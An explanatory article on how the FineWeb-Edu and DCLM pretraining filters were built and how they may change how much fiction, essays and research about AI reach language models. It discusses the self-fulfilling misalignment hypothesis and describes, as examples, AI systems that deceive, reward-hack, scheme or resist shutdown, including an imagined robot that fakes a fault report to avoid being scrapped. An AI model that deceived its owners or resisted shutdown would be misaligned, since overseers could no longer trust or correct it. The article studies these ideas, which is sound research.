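# How the quality filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM change what language models read about AI

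## Web corpora, quality filters and text about AI

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are two large, freely available collections of English web text for training language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb-Edu in 2024, and a large research collaboration released DCLM (short for DataComp-LM) the same year. Both projects started with pages from across the public web, scored every page with a small classifier, and discarded about nine-tenths of the text. They designed the filters to raise models' scores on standard tests, but discarding that much text also changes the mix of what remains, which includes stories, arguments and research about artificial intelligence.

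### Pretraining

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions in the style of an exam paper.

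Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*). In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses, and in preference learning, it learns to tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones.

The SmolLM2 team trained its small model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on about 11 trillion tokens at a computing cost of around $250,000. The team could not afford to repeat the full run for every choice of data it wanted to try. Many researchers with less money use a ready-made corpus, so the decisions of a few corpus builders affect many models.

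### From crawl to corpus

Most groups lack the resources to copy the web themselves, so open corpora usually begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007 and holds petabytes of data. Its raw text is poor training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the cleaning steps used to turn Common Crawl into FineWeb, the parent collection of FineWeb-Edu. Other corpus builders use much the same steps.

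A program first extracts the main text from each page, removing code and menus. Rule-based filters then discard some of the pages. FineWeb's rules drop addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language detector does not recognise as English, and pages with repetitive text. Other rules are based on how the text is laid out. For example, one removes any page on which at least two-thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters.

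None of these shape rules depends on a page's subject, but they can still remove more pages on some subjects than on others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CuraWeb*, their paper on a new corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, that a common rule on the share of alphabetic characters removes mathematics along with garbled text. The standard rules at their usual settings would have kept 32.6% of the team's documents, while a looser set kept 87.3%.

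The next job is removing duplicates, since the web is full of mirrors and copies. FineWeb's procedure looks for pages at least 75% alike and keeps one from each cluster. Here Penedo and colleagues ran into a surprise. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, only a tenth of the oldest material survived, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than a model trained on what the procedure had thrown away. They went back to treating each snapshot separately. (They also ran some of their rules after this step, so the order is not rigid.)

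The last step is the quality classifier, a small model that scores each document to decide whether it enters the corpus. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for one recent pipeline, which started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after rule-based filtering and 9.7 billion after deduplication. Under 4% of the documents reached the classifier. Much of what a quality classifier rejects is therefore ordinary readable English, not spam or gibberish.

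### The two filters

FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores every FineWeb page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages that score 3 or above. These pages contain 1.3 trillion tokens, a little under 9% of FineWeb.

DCLM is about three times as large as FineWeb-Edu, at 3.8 trillion tokens. Its classifier, which runs on a simple and very fast program called fastText, scores each page by how closely it resembles answers to instructions or popular explanatory answers on Reddit. DCLM keeps the top-scoring 10% of a pool that, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

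The case for cutting this much text rests on benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models that were identical except for their data, each on 350 billion tokens. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. Ben Allal and colleagues then compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM under the same conditions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU (37.5% to 35.5%), while the one trained on DCLM scored higher on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning (40.1% to 36.2%). They attributed the difference to FineWeb-Edu's educational content and DCLM's more varied, conversational text.

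All these tests measure what a model knows or can work out. None measures a disposition, meaning a tendency to choose one kind of action over another. Penedo and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap by listing as a limitation that they evaluated only on academic benchmarks, without any instruction tuning or alignment.

### Who uses them now

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are still in use two years after their release. Ben Allal and colleagues found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept most of the strengths of both. Together, the two corpora gave them 5.1 trillion tokens. *UltraBERT* (late 2026) reports training a text-encoding model, rather than a chatbot, on a mixture containing 44.1% DCLM and 22.8% FineWeb-Edu. DCLM also supplied all the general web pages for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

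Some developers apply both filters in sequence. DCLM-Edu is DCLM filtered again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so its pages must both resemble instruction answers and look educational. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) used DCLM-Edu to train a 430-million-parameter model, with a minimum score of 2.75 in the first stage and 3.2 in the second. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports training models of up to 3.3 billion parameters on DCLM-Edu pages that score 2 or higher.

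FineWeb-Edu has become a default for small-scale research. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses its 100-billion-token sample as the training text, to save storage and preparation. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) uses FineWeb-Edu as the baseline for a competing educational selection. Its experiments keep the code and mathematics fixed and change only the web text, which makes up 70% of the mixture. One variant combines the competing selection half and half with DCLM.

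Other groups have used FineWeb-Edu's method without using its data. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, wanted FineWeb-Edu for a family of Japanese models but worried about its licence, because Meta's Llama had graded the sample pages used to train its classifier. They repeated the procedure with Qwen3-32B as the grader and scored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. They changed the cutoff, dropping pages that scored below 1, keeping those from 1 up to 2 at a base weight, and giving those at 2 or above four times that weight. By their token counts, this discards just over half of the pool, compared with nine-tenths for FineWeb-Edu. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German version of the educational classifier, for a model small enough to run on a phone.

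Several newer open corpora adapt earlier ones. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, keeps the DCLM recipe for its quality classifier and adds two collections of chatbot conversations to the examples of good text. In a bigger change, the Olmo team sorted pages into 24 topics and then ranked them by quality within each topic, which gave them 480 bins to sample from in whatever proportion they liked. About a third of the web documents in their pool contributed to the final mixture. *UltraX* (2026) draws on two more descendants of FineWeb, Ultra-FineWeb and FineWeb-ProX, each produced with a different filter.

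CuraWeb is the most direct challenge to these filters. Li and colleagues write that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM "constitute the core of LLM pretraining data" and argue that relying on a single quality score narrows the range of text and pushes out rare knowledge. Their 2-trillion-token alternative balances several quality scores against diversity, and 3-billion-parameter models trained on it beat their baselines by 1.8% on average. That gain is hard to attribute to the classifiers alone, because CuraWeb also changed the filtering rules and the removal of duplicates. The word "core" applies at most to open research, since many developers do not publish their corpora, although Penedo and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also used educational classifiers on private data.

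### Alignment-relevant content

Text about AI is a small part of any web corpus, but it matters disproportionately if it affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. Alignment-relevant content is text that could shape how a model predicts an AI, or an agent in general, will behave.

Fiction about AI is the most obvious example of relevant text. HAL 9000 and its many successors lie to their crews and resist shutdown. Essays and papers on AI risk describe similar conduct, including reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its trainers measure success, and scheming, where it hides its real aims until it can act on them. Forum debate matters too, since much of the argument about AI risk has taken place in posts and comments on sites such as LessWrong. Essays about AI going well are just as relevant. First-person narrative may matter even when it doesn't mention AI, because its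 "I" explains what it wants and then acts, and an assistant also speaks as "I".

These genres can share a topic but differ in format, meaning the kind of text they are. For example, a short story and a technical paper can both be about deceptive machines. A classifier that scores pages for how educational they are, or for how much they resemble a helpful answer, may well score the two differently.

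Interest in what language models read about AI comes from a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed it under that name in March 2025. He argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about how powerful models will have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. The idea itself is older. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) credit Turner along with essays by the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025) and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024).

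The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, when the model learns to predict many passages in which AI systems deceive people or grab power, and comes to associate being an AI with acting that way. When a developer later gives it the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a character would do, and the association affects that prediction even though nothing in the conversation mentions the stories or papers it came from. Researchers call this kind of transfer out-of-context learning. Tice and colleagues call the result the alignment prior, meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when it takes on a particular persona.

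Turner called the problem still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and others doubt that it matters much. One commenter on his essay expected a sufficiently capable system to rediscover deception however clean its training data was. Turner replied that this misses the point. He accepts that a model will learn that deception exists, but he worries that training an AI on the claim that "AI deceives" could make it more inclined to deceive.

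AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 includes deceptive AI systems, raises a different doubt in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group argues that models learn from almost everything ever written, including thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, so one more makes little difference. If that turns out to be wrong, the group says, developers should clean the training data and people should keep talking about the risks. Turner agrees that people should keep talking, and added a note to his essay asking readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversation alone.

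A model trained on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM sees only about a tenth of the web text left after cleaning, and the people who chose that tenth had exam questions and helpful answers in mind. The amount of AI fiction or AI-risk writing online therefore can't tell us which of these genres get through the filters, or in what proportions. The argument that such text is a tiny fraction of the total is reasonable for the web as a whole, but it may not hold for the filtered data.

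The filters' effect on text about AI also matters for experiments that test whether such text shapes a model's dispositions. Researchers add or remove text about AI and compare the resulting model with one trained on an unaltered baseline corpus. Tice and colleagues, who ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis, used DCLM as the baseline. They call the comparison model "Unfiltered" because they removed no writing about AI from its corpus, but DCLM's classifier had already discarded nine-tenths of the pool. If the classifier discarded AI fiction and AI-safety papers at different rates, the effects measured against this baseline may not hold for models trained on a different corpus.

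## How FineWeb-Edu's educational-value classifier was built

Whether a filter treats stories and technical papers differently depends on how its makers defined a good page. Many earlier filters used a program trained to recognise text resembling a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Hugging Face avoided that method when it made FineWeb, arguing that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of writing in some dialects. For FineWeb-Edu, the team wrote a description of educational value, had a large language model score a sample of pages against it, and trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores.

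The large model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Running it over all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues had it score about 460,000 pages drawn at random from a single early-2024 snapshot of the web. (The team's longer web report, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, gives the number as 500,000.) The small classifier learned about educational value only from Llama's scores on those pages.

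### The rubric

Llama received each page inside a prompt of about 300 words, which *FineWeb Datasheet*, the supplement to the paper, prints in full. The prompt sets out five criteria, each worth one point:

1. The page contains some basic information on an educational topic, even if there are advertisements around it.
2. The page touches on matters "pertinent to education" but does not follow educational standards closely. It may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
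3. The page is coherent and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". It may resemble the opening of a textbook or a basic tutorial, and it may have faults, such as ideas too complex for grade school.
4. The page is highly useful for teaching at "a level not higher than grade school" and has a clear, consistent style. It could pass for a textbook chapter, with "exercises and solutions" and little irrelevant material.
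5. The page is outstanding and "perfectly suited for teaching" young children. It follows detailed reasoning, is easy to read, and contains nothing complex or non-educational.

Llama then wrote a justification of up to 100 words and gave the total. The team had tried several formats, including one where the model picks a single grade from a set of descriptions, and found that adding up points worked best. But the scale is only loosely additive, because the second criterion mostly describes faults, and a flawless page could not earn that point if Llama applied the wording literally. In practice, Llama has to treat the criteria as successive levels and choose the one that fits the page.

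Penedo and colleagues used a grade-school standard to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. Difficulty mainly prevents a page from earning the fourth point or higher. The third criterion explicitly allows ideas that are too hard for grade school, and the team says that a cutoff of 3 let it keep some advanced pages.

The rubric gives no credit for literary merit, for arguing a disputed claim well, or for truthfully describing something that happened to the writer. Clear style counts only as an aid to teaching. The fifth criterion mentions detailed reasoning, but a page must already suit a primary-school class to get that far. A story, polemic or memoir can still earn points if Llama rates it as useful in a lesson.

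The rubric also has no criterion for accuracy. The accepted pages that Hugging Face shows as a preview of FineWeb-Edu include one on using a "Chinese pregnancy calendar" to predict the sex of an unborn baby, which scored 3.13. A page from NASA's *Astronomy Picture of the Day*, with an explanation by a professional astronomer, scored 2.88. One pair doesn't show how often an inaccurate page outscores an accurate one, but nothing in the rubric would prevent it.

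A different annotator would have produced a somewhat different corpus. The team also tried two versions of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The larger version gave scores similar to Llama's, while the smaller one gave higher scores and did not fully follow the scale. Averaging the three models' scores raised the totals, and training on the pages selected this way gave worse results than using Llama alone, perhaps because more poor pages got through. The software library documented in NVIDIA's *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* offers both the original classifier and a Mixtral variant trained on the same sample pages.

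### The small classifier

The classifier starts with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use embeddings to match queries with documents. Penedo and colleagues took an existing embedding model, Snowflake's Arctic-embed-m, and added a final step that turns its output into a score:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

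Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers that represent the page, w₁ to wₙ are weights, and b is a constant. The team trained only the weights and the constant, in 20 passes over 410,000 of Llama's scores, and left the embedding model unchanged. The classifier can therefore use only differences that appear in the pages' numbers. If two essays on the same subject get nearly the same numbers, they will also get nearly the same score, even if one is careful and the other is nonsense.

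Snowflake gives 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 words of English, as the regular input limit for the embedding model's family. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a user, divonysus, asked how the team had handled longer pages, and a member of the Hugging Face organisation replied that the program truncates them. The classifier therefore scores only the opening of a longer page, but the filter keeps or discards the whole page. The longest page in the preview has about 159,000 tokens, so its score is based on roughly 0.3% of its text.

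Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of data-centre chip. The team spent more than ten times as long, 80,000 hours, training test models for the project. The short window helps reduce the computing needed for scoring, since the model doesn't process most of a long page.

Penedo and colleagues report that the small model has an F1 score of 82% for separating pages that Llama scored 3 or higher from the rest. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted pages that qualified) with recall (the share of qualifying pages that the classifier accepted). Hugging Face's model card, *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives the full counts for 46,867 pages held back from training. The classifier accepted 3,513 of these pages, and Llama had scored 76% of those at 3 or higher. But the classifier rejected 38% of all the pages that Llama had scored that high, so its F1 for educational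 pages alone is 68%. Its F1 for pages scored below 3 is 97%, but a high score is easy to get on these pages because they make up nine-tenths of the sample. The published 82% is close to the average of the two figures.

The same counts show how a page's chance of survival rises with Llama's score:

| Llama's score | Share of sample pages | Share of these that the classifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
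| 0 | 12.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 55% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 86% |

More than two-thirds of pages got a 0 or a 1 from Llama, and the classifier removed almost all of them. Its mistakes cluster around the cutoff. Of the 1,660 pages it wrongly rejected, it gave 1,589 a 2, one point too low to be kept. The model card attributes most of the disagreement to noise in Llama's scores. This is plausible, since a model applying a vague rubric will be inconsistent in choosing between 2 and 3. Whatever the cause, a page that Llama scored at exactly 3 had little better than an even chance of getting into the corpus. For a genre that usually earns a 2 or a 3, the classifier's quirks matter about as much as the wording of the rubric.

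The model card warns that at higher scores the classifier may overfit to "academic looking content". Hugging Face later used the same method to select code for training, and the card for one of the resulting classifiers, *stack edu classifier cpp*, has a similar warning about thoroughly commented code. In both cases the concern is that the small model has learned what good documents usually look like and will accept anything that looks similar.

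The team treated Llama's scores as the truth, so these figures measure the classifier's agreement with Llama, not with teachers. An F1 of 100% would mean only that the classifier agreed perfectly with Llama. Human re-annotation of the pages was a separate, later test.

### Why the cutoff is 3

The classifier's raw output is a number such as 2.77, which the team rounds to the nearest whole number. A page therefore needs a raw score of just over 2.5 to meet FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3. Of the 40 accepted pages in Hugging Face's preview, 25 have raw scores below 3. Rounding also makes other projects' cutoffs hard to compare. The minimum of 2.75 that Grigorev used with DCLM-Edu is stricter than FineWeb-Edu's 3, even though the number is lower.

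The pages that scored just above the cutoff include a newspaper editorial against housing discrimination (2.69), an appreciation of Jane Austen's heroines (2.75) and a conference abstract on gamma-ray bursts (2.77). So the filter can keep argument and technical writing, though it would have removed all three pages if the team had set the cutoff at a raw score of 3.

To choose the cutoff, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on pages scoring at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average benchmark score. A higher cutoff improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. It would also leave very little text, because the classifier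 gave a 4 or 5 to only about 1% of pages in the held-out sample.

A cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, a little over a third of FineWeb, compared with 1.3 trillion for a cutoff of 3. Models trained on the larger set did better than those trained on plain FineWeb but worse than those trained on the smaller set. Hugging Face released the larger set as a separate dataset for people who need more text.

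The evidence for this choice is fairly thin. Each model in the comparison trained on 28 billion tokens according to the paper, but 8 billion according to Hugging Face's web report. Hugging Face says there that the tokens all came from the snapshot that had supplied the pages for Llama, and cautions that they might not represent the whole dataset. But the team then tested the chosen cutoff at a larger scale, training a model on 350 billion tokens from all the snapshots.

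That larger run produced the gains on MMLU and ARC described earlier. Scores also rose on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, though the paper shows that gain only in a chart. Scores on HellaSwag fell slightly. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed 300 billion to reach about the same score.

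These results show that the filter works for its intended purpose. They are weaker evidence of quality in general, because the tests that improved most resemble the rubric. ARC's questions come from grade-school science exams, and the rubric favours material for teaching grade-school children. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses gets 25%, and both models were still close to that score. The drop on HellaSwag fits the same pattern, since continuing an everyday scene has little to do with a school curriculum.

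Penedo and colleagues also measured their models' perplexity on different kinds of text. Perplexity reflects how poorly a model predicts each token on average, so lower is better. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had much lower perplexity than the FineWeb model on arXiv research papers (23.4 versus 32.3), but higher perplexity on books (24.0 versus 22.1) and Reddit (29.9 versus 23.8). The arXiv result is surprising because the rubric was designed to limit technical pages. Its grade-school wording may have kept research papers out of the top scores without pushing them below the cutoff. But perplexity is only indirect evidence of what a corpus contains, and counting the genres that remain after filtering would require a separate audit.

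The team chose a cutoff of 3 because it gave the best average on a particular set of tests, not because it marks a natural boundary between educational and other writing. A team that cared more about everyday scenes, or about predicting fiction well, could reasonably have set a lower cutoff with the same classifier.

### A worked example

Three imaginary pages about AI can serve as examples. The first is a short story told by a warehouse robot that learns its owners plan to scrap it and fakes a fault report to delay them. The second is an encyclopedia-style article about the story. It explains what a robot is, outlines the plot and describes the main themes. The third is a technical essay on AI risk, which argues that a system trained to pursue a goal may resist being switched off because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The essay defines its terms and answers two objections.

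The scores in the table illustrate how someone might apply the rubric to each page. Neither Llama nor the classifier has scored these pages.

| Criterion | Robot story | Article about the story | AI-risk essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some basic educational information | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Elements pertinent to education | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Coherent, introduces concepts from the curriculum | No | Yes | Doubtful |
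| 4. Like a textbook chapter, at grade-school level | No | No | No |
| 5. Outstanding for teaching young children | No | No | No |
| Illustrative total | 1 or 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

The story gets the first point only if a reader counts a few facts about warehouses as educational information. Someone who remembers reading stories at school might give it a second. On a plain reading, it can't get the third, because it dramatises a robot's choice without introducing any concept as a lesson would. Better writing wouldn't raise the score, because the rubric includes no points for it.

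The article covers the same robot and deception, but explains them as an outside observer would. It earns three points because it defines a term, sets out events in order and names themes, much as the introduction to a textbook unit would. It doesn't score higher because it is short and has no exercises.

The essay is the hardest to score. It is coherent, and the third criterion allows for ideas beyond grade school, but a strict reader could object that AI risk isn't on the school curriculum. A more generous reader could call the essay an introduction to computing or ethics and award the third point. The fourth point is much less likely, since the rubric requires concepts that "aren't too advanced for grade school students".

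If Llama gave these totals, the averages in the earlier table would give the story between a 0.3% and 7% chance of being kept, the article about 55%, and the essay either 7% or 55%, depending on the disputed point. Those averages cover all kinds of pages, so the true rates for fiction or AI essays could be quite different. Tests that rewrite a text in another style while keeping its content can check the comparison more directly.

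The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it scores an essay on its opening. That opening might define the essay's terms, or it might be a 400-word reply to another blogger that comes before the argument.

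## How DCLM's instruction-likeness classifier was built

DCLM's classifier would process every word of that essay, including the reply to the other blogger, but it would ignore most of the word order. It uses fastText, a very simple text classifier that Facebook released in 2016. The DCLM team trained it on two sets of documents, one containing answers to instructions along with explanations from Reddit, and the other containing ordinary web pages. The classifier learned which words and word pairs are more typical of each set. A page's instruction-likeness score is the classifier's estimated probability that the page came from the first set.

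The DCLM team defined a good page only through its choice of training examples, with no written rubric like FineWeb-Edu's 300-word prompt.

### From words to a probability

Vaishaal Shankar, a member of the DCLM team, goes through the calculation in a lecture titled *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*. The program first breaks a page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. "Plants need light" gives three words and two pairs ("plants need" and "need light"). Each of these features has a vector, a list of 100 numbers that the program learned in training. The program averages the vectors of all n features on the page:

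h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

It then multiplies the 100 numbers in h by one set of weights for the first pile and by another set for the second, and adds up each set of products. This gives two totals, a and b. A standard formula called softmax turns them into a probability:

P(first pile) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The result depends only on the difference between a and b, and a little algebra shows that this difference is itself an average. If c is the first set of weights minus the second, then

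a − b = (c·v₁ + c·v₂ + … + c·vₙ) / n

where c·v₁ means multiplying the matching numbers in c and v₁ and adding up the results. Since c doesn't change after training, every word and every pair has one fixed number attached to it. A positive number pushes a page towards the first pile and a negative number pushes it towards the second. Suppose, to invent some values, that the five features of "plants need light" had the numbers 1, 2, 0, 3 and −1. Their average is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 73%.

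The classifier is therefore equivalent to a very long list of words and phrases with a number beside each. The DCLM team released the trained classifier publicly as mlfoundations' *fasttext-oh-eli5*, a single 2.39-gigabyte file. If each of the 100 numbers in a vector takes the usual four bytes, the file has room for almost 6 million vectors.

Because the classifier averages over the whole page, a long page has no advantage over a short one, and a forum thread with one excellent answer among forty jokes gets a score that mostly reflects the jokes. The word "light" contributes the same number in a physics lesson as in a beer advertisement, and only the word pairs that include it differ. A false explanation in the right vocabulary will score about as well as a true one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has the same weakness, but it starts from an embedding model that reflects a text's meaning. DCLM's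 classifier learned its vectors only from its two sets of training documents, and only to tell those sets apart.

The advantage of fastText is that it needs little compute. Training takes minutes on an ordinary processor, according to Shankar. FineWeb-Edu's classifier needed 6,000 hours of H100 time to score all of FineWeb. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText can score the same amount of text in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no H100s.

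### What the two piles contain

The first pile has about 200,000 documents from two places. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions paired with responses that the pseudonymous developer teknium compiled to turn base models into assistants. Willison's *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* describes the release as a 2-gigabyte file of over a million examples from various sources. GPT-4 wrote most of it, according to teknium's model card, *OpenHermes 2.5*. The subjects include coding, mathematics, general writing, reasoning and role-play.

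The other source is ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like inflation or how magnets work. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DCLM team made positive examples by joining each question thread to the answers with the most karma (votes from other Reddit users).

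The second pile also has about 200,000 documents, sampled at random from web pages that had passed rule-based cleaning. The rules follow those used for an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb. Nobody checked whether these pages were bad, and many must have been good, since a random sample of the cleaned web includes competent journalism, useful manuals and a few fine essays.

The classifier sorts pages into "hq" and "cc". These labels record where the training documents came from ("cc" stands for Common Crawl), though mlfoundations explains them as "high-quality" and "low-quality", with both terms in quotation marks. A page scores high when it uses words that are more common in OpenHermes and ELI5 than on the web at large, so the score works as an estimate of a likelihood ratio.

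*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines outliers from a fastText classifier trained on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's. Many pages that the classifier gave a near-0% probability of being high-quality were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and perhaps other writing that isn't in question-and-answer form, as low-quality. This explanation fits the design, because news is common in a random sample of the web and rare in OpenHermes and ELI5, so training pushes phrases typical of news towards negative weights however good the reporting is. But the evidence comes from individual cases and a replica of DCLM's classifier, so it doesn't show how much good journalism the actual filter removes.

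The same reasoning should apply to short stories, memoirs and polemics, except where they resemble text in OpenHermes. The classifier's positive examples also include GPT-4's responses to creative-writing and role-play requests, so some kinds of fiction have a better chance of passing the filter than they would if the positive examples came only from ELI5.

GPT-4 wrote a large part of the text that web pages have to resemble to pass DCLM's filter, so the instruction-likeness score partly measures how much a page reads like GPT-4. A language model also helped build FineWeb-Edu's filter, but its role was different: Llama graded web pages written by humans.

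### How the team chose this classifier

DCLM began as a competition in data selection. Entrants build a training set, use it to train a model with a fixed design and recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Since only the data varies, better scores mean better data, at least for those tasks. The organisers built their own entry, the DCLM corpus, from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, keeping only about 1.4% of the original documents.

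The main measure is Core, the average over 22 of the tasks, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. Core includes HellaSwag, PIQA, both levels of ARC and several other reading and reasoning tests. It is less tied to the school curriculum than the tests on which FineWeb-Edu improved scores most.

Running every experiment on a large model would have taken far too much compute, so the team did much of its searching on small ones. The rankings carried over fairly well to larger models. Shankar reports a correlation of 0.84 between results for the smallest models, which had 412 million parameters, and results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, it was 0.96.

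At the 1-billion scale, the team compared fastText with several other filters. Text cleaned by rules alone gave a Core score of 27.5. Keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is, lowered the score to 26.1, which suggests that popular sites don't make especially good training text. Asking Mistral-7B, a small language model, whether each document was useful gave 28.6, and keeping the text with the lowest perplexity gave 29.0. The fastText classifier scored highest, at 30.2.

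The Mistral result is not evidence against FineWeb-Edu's approach, because FineWeb-Edu used a model ten times larger, a detailed rubric and a fitted cutoff.

The team then varied the examples in the first pile and the share of pages to keep, this time with 7-billion-parameter models:

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
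| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenWebText2 contains pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. Earlier filters relied on trusted sources like it and Wikipedia, but both did badly here. RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, scored 36.9 in a separate comparison of existing corpora. It used a different method to extract text, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but on this evidence a filter trained to find pages like Wikipedia may have been no better than no classifier.

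The MMLU column deserves less weight, since half of the models in the table did no better than guessing.

The choice of examples mattered more than any setting of the program. Replacing Wikipedia with OpenHermes and ELI5 raised the Core score by 5.3 points, while tightening the cutoff from 20% to 10% raised it by 2.3. When the classifier used only single words, without word pairs, Core fell from 41.0 to 40.0, so most of the benefit comes from vocabulary alone.

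Scores were still rising as the filter tightened to 10%, the strictest cutoff in the table. The experiments therefore show that 10% beats 15% and 20%, but not that it is the best value. A team that needs less text might do better with 5%. A stricter cutoff would have meant a smaller corpus, which is a drawback for anyone training on trillions of tokens.

FineWeb-Edu keeps every page that reaches a fixed score. DCLM instead ranks the pages and keeps the top tenth of its pool, so a page with a low probability can get in as long as nine-tenths of the others score lower. Most of the resulting corpus therefore need not look much like a chatbot's answer.

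### Why it works, and how well it has held up

Shankar says "we don't really know" why instruction data makes such a good target. He guesses that it helps that the examples are clear and explanatory, cover many subjects, and contain a lot of information without boilerplate. He also suggests that their question-and-answer structure matches the format of the tests. If that match explains much of the gain, the filter is partly selecting for exam practice, and its advantage could shrink on tasks that don't resemble an exam.

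Anyone can download the classifier file and compute the score attached to each word, so his description of it as a black box is a little unfair. It is still unclear why text with high-scoring words trains better models.

The DCLM team compared its filters with human judgements of individual pages and found that the judgements had only limited value for identifying good pretraining data. So "quality" in DCLM means whatever raised the Core score, and rejecting a page that a reader finds excellent is not necessarily an error by that standard.

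Shankar reports that models trained on DCLM still improve as usual with instruction tuning, despite a worry that filtering with instruction data would use up those gains. The corpus contains only web pages that resemble the OpenHermes examples, not the examples themselves.

The OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier has done less well in later comparisons. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), it reached an average benchmark score of 51.37%, effectively tied with the 51.28% from a method that combined scores from Llama with BERT, a small neural network that reads words in context. BETR, which ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, got 53.8%. Its higher score is hardly surprising, since it targets the tests directly. The result lends some support to the idea that DCLM's examples work partly because they resemble the test format.

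FastText's simplicity may also limit how well the filter works. *Fasttext vs BERT*, an experiment from the open-source Marin project, trained both kinds of classifier on the same positive examples (questions from MMLU) and used each to select web pages for training a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The model trained on the 20% of pages that BERT ranked highest was generally the best at predicting the evaluation texts. The experiment didn't use OpenHermes or ELI5, so it tested fastText but not DCLM's filter.

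Other corpus builders use the classifier as one of several signals. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, runs it unchanged alongside a second fastText classifier, whose positive examples are a mix of synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational.

### Pages in the voice of an AI

GPT-4 wrote much of OpenHermes, so one might expect many of the classifier's positive examples to contain an assistant talking about itself. Chatbots of that period often began answers with "As an AI language model". If this phrase had appeared thousands of times in the positive examples, the classifier could favour any page in which a machine speaks in the first person, including fiction.

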